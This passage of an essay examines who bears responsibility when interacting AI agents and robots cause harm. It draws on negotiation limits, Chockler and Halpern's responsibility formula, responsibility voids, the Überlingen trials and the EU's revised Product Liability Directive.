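Representing everyone affected could also make negotiation too slow to be useful. People who are absent from the negotiation could instead set limits beforehand. For instance, residents might vote on hours when the drone may not fly over their homes, and the parties to any later negotiation would have to respect those hours.

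### What should not be negotiable

Memon et al. and Autili et al. both have agents negotiate within limits set by law and safety. These limits are a sensible minimum, but they can leave too much open to bargaining. In RobEthiChor's trials, users graded 17 dispositions, including precedence for disabled people, which Alice graded 4 and Bob graded 3. If one passenger cannot use the stairs and the other merely prefers the lift, the first passenger's access to the upper floor should not depend on how the other graded that disposition.

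Agents should not negotiate over a claim if losing it would cause severe or irreversible harm, or if the person who would lose it has no say. They should not trade anyone's physical safety or urgent medical care for another person's convenience. Alice may let her robot reveal her injury to get the lift sooner, but the robots may not reveal Carol's. Even Alice's consent means little if she cannot refuse without losing a service she needs.

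Such a limit needs a different kind of rule from a preference. Under Batzorig and colleagues' formula, an agent may accept a violation if avoiding it would require a large enough change of course. The weight *η* increases the penalty for violations but does not forbid them. To protect a right, designers would need something like Ghasemi and Crowley's filter, which blocks forbidden actions outright.

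Non-negotiable claims can still conflict. If two hospitals' programs each request the last ventilator for a patient who needs it, both patients have a claim to life, and no rule can satisfy both. The claims are non-negotiable in the sense that neither program may trade its patient's chance of survival for something less important, such as a lower bill. People should decide in advance which medical facts determine priority, and a clinician should break any tie. Neither program should be able to get the ventilator by grading its own patient's condition higher.

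## Who is responsible when no single agent chose the harm?

Suppose the two hospitals' programs both follow their rules, and one patient gets the last ventilator while the other dies. An agent is causally responsible for the death if its behaviour contributed to it, as a power cut might have done. Moral responsibility makes someone a fair target for blame. Legal responsibility is a penalty or a duty to pay that the law imposes on a person or organisation, sometimes without fault. In *Collective Responsibility Gaps*, Collins also distinguishes prospective responsibility, which concerns what somebody ought to do from now on.

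An artificial agent can be causally responsible without being morally or legally responsible. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, hold people morally responsible only if they can act intentionally, plan, and tell right from wrong. A program can plan, but a moral rule that someone wrote into it is weak evidence that it can tell right from wrong. A program also has no money of its own to pay compensation and cannot serve a sentence. The courts and the EU law discussed below assign responsibility only to people, companies and a state.

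### Many hands and responsibility gaps

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands". As Braham and van Hees quote him, so many officials contribute to a government's decisions in so many ways that it is difficult "even in principle" to identify who is morally responsible for the outcome. Harm caused by interacting agents can involve even more contributors. For each agent, one company may have trained the model, another may have built the software around it, and an owner may have configured it. The harm may also depend on agents that belong to strangers.

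The philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for a problem that can arise with a single machine and a single maker. If a machine keeps learning after its release, its maker and its user may be unable to predict or control what it does. It then seems unfair to blame them for its behaviour and pointless to blame the machine.

A company may know that its learning robot could cause harm without being able to predict which harm. If the risk was unreasonable, people can blame the company for choosing to release the robot anyway, so the responsibility gap is narrower than it first appears.

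### How decisive was each agent?

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a way to measure an agent's part in an outcome:

degree of responsibility = 1/(*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the agent's act becomes decisive, meaning that a different act would have changed the outcome. An agent whose act was not a cause of the outcome has a degree of 0.

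Suppose a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0. Five voters would have to switch sides, making it 6 to 5, before any remaining supporter's vote became decisive. So *k* is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate instead wins by 6 to 5, each of the six winning voters is already decisive, so *k* is 0 and each has a degree of 1. The five losing voters have a degree of 0.

The same formula works for agents that cause a harm together. Suppose three delivery robots stop in a hospital corridor at the same moment, and a porter cannot get a patient's bed through to surgery. Each robot's degree of responsibility depends on how many robots it takes to block the bed.

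| Robots needed to block the bed | Others that must move before one robot is decisive (*k*) | Degree of responsibility of each robot |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 1/3 |
| Two | 1 | 1/2 |
| Three | 0 | 1 |

The three degrees add up to 1 in the top row, 1.5 in the middle row and 3 in the bottom row. The formula therefore does not divide a fixed amount of responsibility, so a court could not use it directly to split damages. But it shows that acting with others reduces an agent's responsibility only if the others made its contribution unnecessary.

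The result also depends on how somebody models the event. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits first. Her degree of responsibility for breaking it is 1 if the model allows for Billy throwing and missing, but 1/2 if it rules that out because his throws are always accurate. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) accepts that there may be no "right" model. Experts for a robot's maker and for an injured patient could therefore calculate different degrees from the same records.

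Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility. An agent's degree of blame is the degree of responsibility it should expect, given its beliefs before it acts. For example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, knowing that only one of them has live bullets but not which one. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. In the corridor, suppose one stopped robot is enough to block the bed, and a robot thinks it is equally likely to be the only one that stops or one of three. Its degree of blame is (½ × 1) + (½ × ⅓), or 2/3.

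The calculation can also use the beliefs an agent should have had. A doctor who has never heard of a drug's side effects has no blame relative to his actual beliefs, but may have a great deal if the side effects are well documented. Likewise, a robot without a sensor for approaching beds may have a degree of blame of 0, while its designers have a high one because they should have known that beds are moved through hospital corridors.

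These numbers do not determine who is morally responsible. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out an agent's intentions and alternatives, which they think moral judgement requires. They also apply the formula to the states of a computer program, which nobody would hold morally responsible. For an artificial agent, the "degree of responsibility" is best read as a measure of causal responsibility.

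### When nobody is responsible

Braham and van Hees set three conditions for moral responsibility. The person must be an agent, must have contributed causally to the outcome, and must have had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it. A "responsibility void" occurs when several people's actions produce an outcome for which none of them meets all three conditions.

In their simplest example, two friends forget to agree where to meet. They choose different places from two equally likely ones and miss each other. Neither had an option with a lower chance of failure, so neither is responsible. The same reasoning applies when lives are at stake. Suppose two human rescue crews without radios replaced the robots at the collapsed building, and each thought the other equally likely to go to either group of survivors. If they split up, neither crew would be responsible for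 the failure to meet.

The philosopher Philip Pettit has described how voting can also create a responsibility void. Suppose three officials decide whether a medical drone may fly. They vote on whether the delivery is urgent, whether the weather is safe and whether the route is clear.

| | Urgent? | Weather safe? | Route clear? | Should it fly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
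| Official B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Official C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

If the procedure combines the majority answers, the drone flies even though all three officials oppose it. Pettit concludes that no individual is responsible if it crashes. Braham and van Hees disagree, because any of the officials could have stopped the flight by answering "no" to every question. There is a responsibility void only if the officials have a duty to answer honestly that rules out such tactical voting. This exception matters for artificial agents because a designer may well require three monitoring programs to report only what they detect, which would rule out the one act that could have prevented the crash.

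Braham and van Hees (2009) argued in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that philosophers were too quick to conclude that individual responsibility disappears in joint action. They thought responsibility voids, where no individual is responsible for an outcome, were unlikely in committees. In a later paper, they found this less convincing outside committees, because failures to coordinate are common and can be serious.

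The later paper also proves that every procedure without a dictator, meaning someone who can force any possible outcome, can lead to either a void or "fragmentation". In fragmentation, people are responsible for different features of the outcome. In the paper's example, a hiring committee ties between Alice and Ben, who both work on social choice theory, and Charlie, an econometrician. The chair casts the deciding vote for Ben. A member who voted for Alice is responsible for the hiring of a social choice theorist but not for the hiring of a man, while the reverse is true of a member who voted for Charlie.

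Braham and van Hees would accept fragmentation to avoid voids, because a void could let culpable managers escape responsibility. Designers of decentralised systems face the same choice, since such systems have no dictator. However, the theorem does not show how often voids occur, and it applies to trivial features of an outcome as well as important ones. It also assumes that everyone involved meets the condition of agency. If all the participants are programs that do not meet it, none of them is responsible for anything, and only the people behind them can be.

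### Responsibility for designing or joining the system

The two rescue crews were not responsible, but whoever sent them out without radios may have been, if that person could have supplied radios. Similar reasoning applies to artificial agents. An owner who connects an agent to an open system exposes other people to it, and could usually have kept it out or limited what it may do.

The reply is strongest when one organisation sets the rules of entry, as Wikipedia does for its bots, and weaker when owners join one at a time and nobody designed the network as a whole. Suppose a network becomes dangerous once it contains 50 agents, and 99 owners each connect one. Forty-nine of the others would have to leave before any one owner's decision became decisive, so each owner's degree of responsibility is only 1/50. The problem of many hands then returns among the owners, who may also have been unable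 to foresee the harm when they joined.

One solution is to assign responsibility before the agents start to interact. An agent's owner might have to name a person who can switch the agent off and must answer complaints about it. If that person ignores a warning, investigators have a specific failure to judge, even if they cannot reconstruct every exchange between the agents.

### What the courts found after Überlingen

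After the Überlingen collision, courts looked beyond the people and machines that had given the conflicting instructions. Eight employees of Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, stood trial in Bülach, near Zurich, for negligent homicide. Swissinfo reported that all eight denied wrongdoing. In September 2007 the court convicted four and acquitted four.

Three of those convicted were managers, who received suspended one-year sentences, according to DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007). The fourth, who was in charge of maintaining the control equipment, was fined 13,500 Swiss francs. The judge said the managers had not taken enough care because they left one controller in charge. The court also found that the four had contributed to a "climate of negligence" at the company, The Independent reported. The court acquitted the controller who was on a break at the time. The controller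 on duty was not on trial because a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision had killed him.

AVweb's *Four Managers at Swiss ATC Facility Convicted of Manslaughter* reports the judge's reasoning that any one of the managers could have averted the collision by making sure that a second controller stayed on duty. If so, each manager's failure to act was decisive. In Chockler and Halpern's terms, *k* was 0 and each manager had a degree of responsibility of 1, however many colleagues shared the duty.

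In July 2006, a civil court in Constance had ruled that Germany had to compensate Bashkirian Airlines for the collision, according to DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* (2006). Skyguide was controlling German airspace that night, but the court held that Germany had never effectively transferred the task of securing it. The state was therefore legally responsible, although no German official had instructed either crew. This is compatible with the criminal ruling, which concerned who had failed in their duties, not whose task it was to secure the airspace.

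### How EU law treats harm from several producers

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software, even if they were not at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Suppose a hospital robot injures a visitor because of a defect in another company's navigation software, which the robot's maker built into it. If her losses are €90,000, she can claim the full amount from either company under joint and several liability. The company that pays can then try to recover a share from the other under national law. If the software company is small, the robot's maker may have agreed by contract not to seek a share from it, but this does not affect the visitor's claim. If a hacker contributed to the accident, that would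 not reduce the companies' liability to her, although her own carelessness might.

She would normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it unless the company proves otherwise. The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), in the version prepared for signature, also addresses Matthias's gap in its recitals, which explain the law's purpose. According to them, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

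The law is less helpful if two unrelated companies' robots injure the visitor together and neither is defective on its own. Joint liability applies only to companies that are each liable. A court must consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with the robot. It might therefore find a robot defective if it cannot cope with common rivals, but an unfamiliar robot that joins an open system may not have been foreseeable.

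Many conflicts between agents also cause harm that this law does not cover. It applies to death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not to breaches of privacy or purely financial losses. It would not help a patient whose records an agent leaked or a driver who paid too much for petrol, though other laws may still apply.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive took effect in December 2024, but EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers older ones. As of June 2026, Hungary was the only country to have adopted its law, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Germany published its law on 27 October. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts will be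 able to order evidence from suppliers and software providers that are not being sued, which could help when several companies' agents were involved. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that Ireland had published no draft by 4 December, although its government said it would meet the deadline.

### How fear of blame can distort a choice

A robot's maker may fear blame and can design the robot accordingly. If any one of the three robots in the corridor is enough to block the bed, all three must move to let it through. If they stay, the delay to the patient causes 12 units of harm (all numbers are invented). Each robot that reverses has a 10% chance of knocking somebody over, which would cause 20 units of harm, so each move has an expected harm of 2 units. Moving all three therefore has an expected harm of 6 units, half as much as leaving them where they are.

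Now suppose people blame a maker when its robot knocks somebody over, but blame nobody when a robot stands still. Each maker expects to be blamed for 2 units if its robot moves and none if it stays, so all three robots stay, and the patient suffers a delay that a better rule would have prevented. The maker of ETHICAA's driverless car would have a similar reason to keep it in its lane.

Charging each maker for the harm multiplied by its robot's degree of responsibility would correct the incentive in this example. If all three robots stayed, each maker would be charged a third of 12 units, or 4, which is more than the 2 units for moving. If another robot moved, the charge for staying would be higher. The charge is a less reliable correction if it takes all three robots to block the bed, because one move would then be enough to clear it and each maker might leave that move to the others.

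Avoiding responsibility can also lead people to act against their values. Braham and van Hees discuss Ralph Nader's supporters in closely contested states in the 2000 US presidential election. To avoid responsibility for George W. Bush's victory, they would have had to vote for Al Gore, which would have made them responsible for Nader's defeat.

The law does not always excuse inaction. The Swiss court convicted managers for what they had failed to do, and under the European Union's directive, a safety product's failure to prevent the damage it was meant to prevent counts against it. But investigators can judge a failure to act only if they know what the agent could have done. If the robots' logs record only movements, a robot that stood still will look blameless. The robots' makers should also record whether each robot detected the bed and how much room it had to move.
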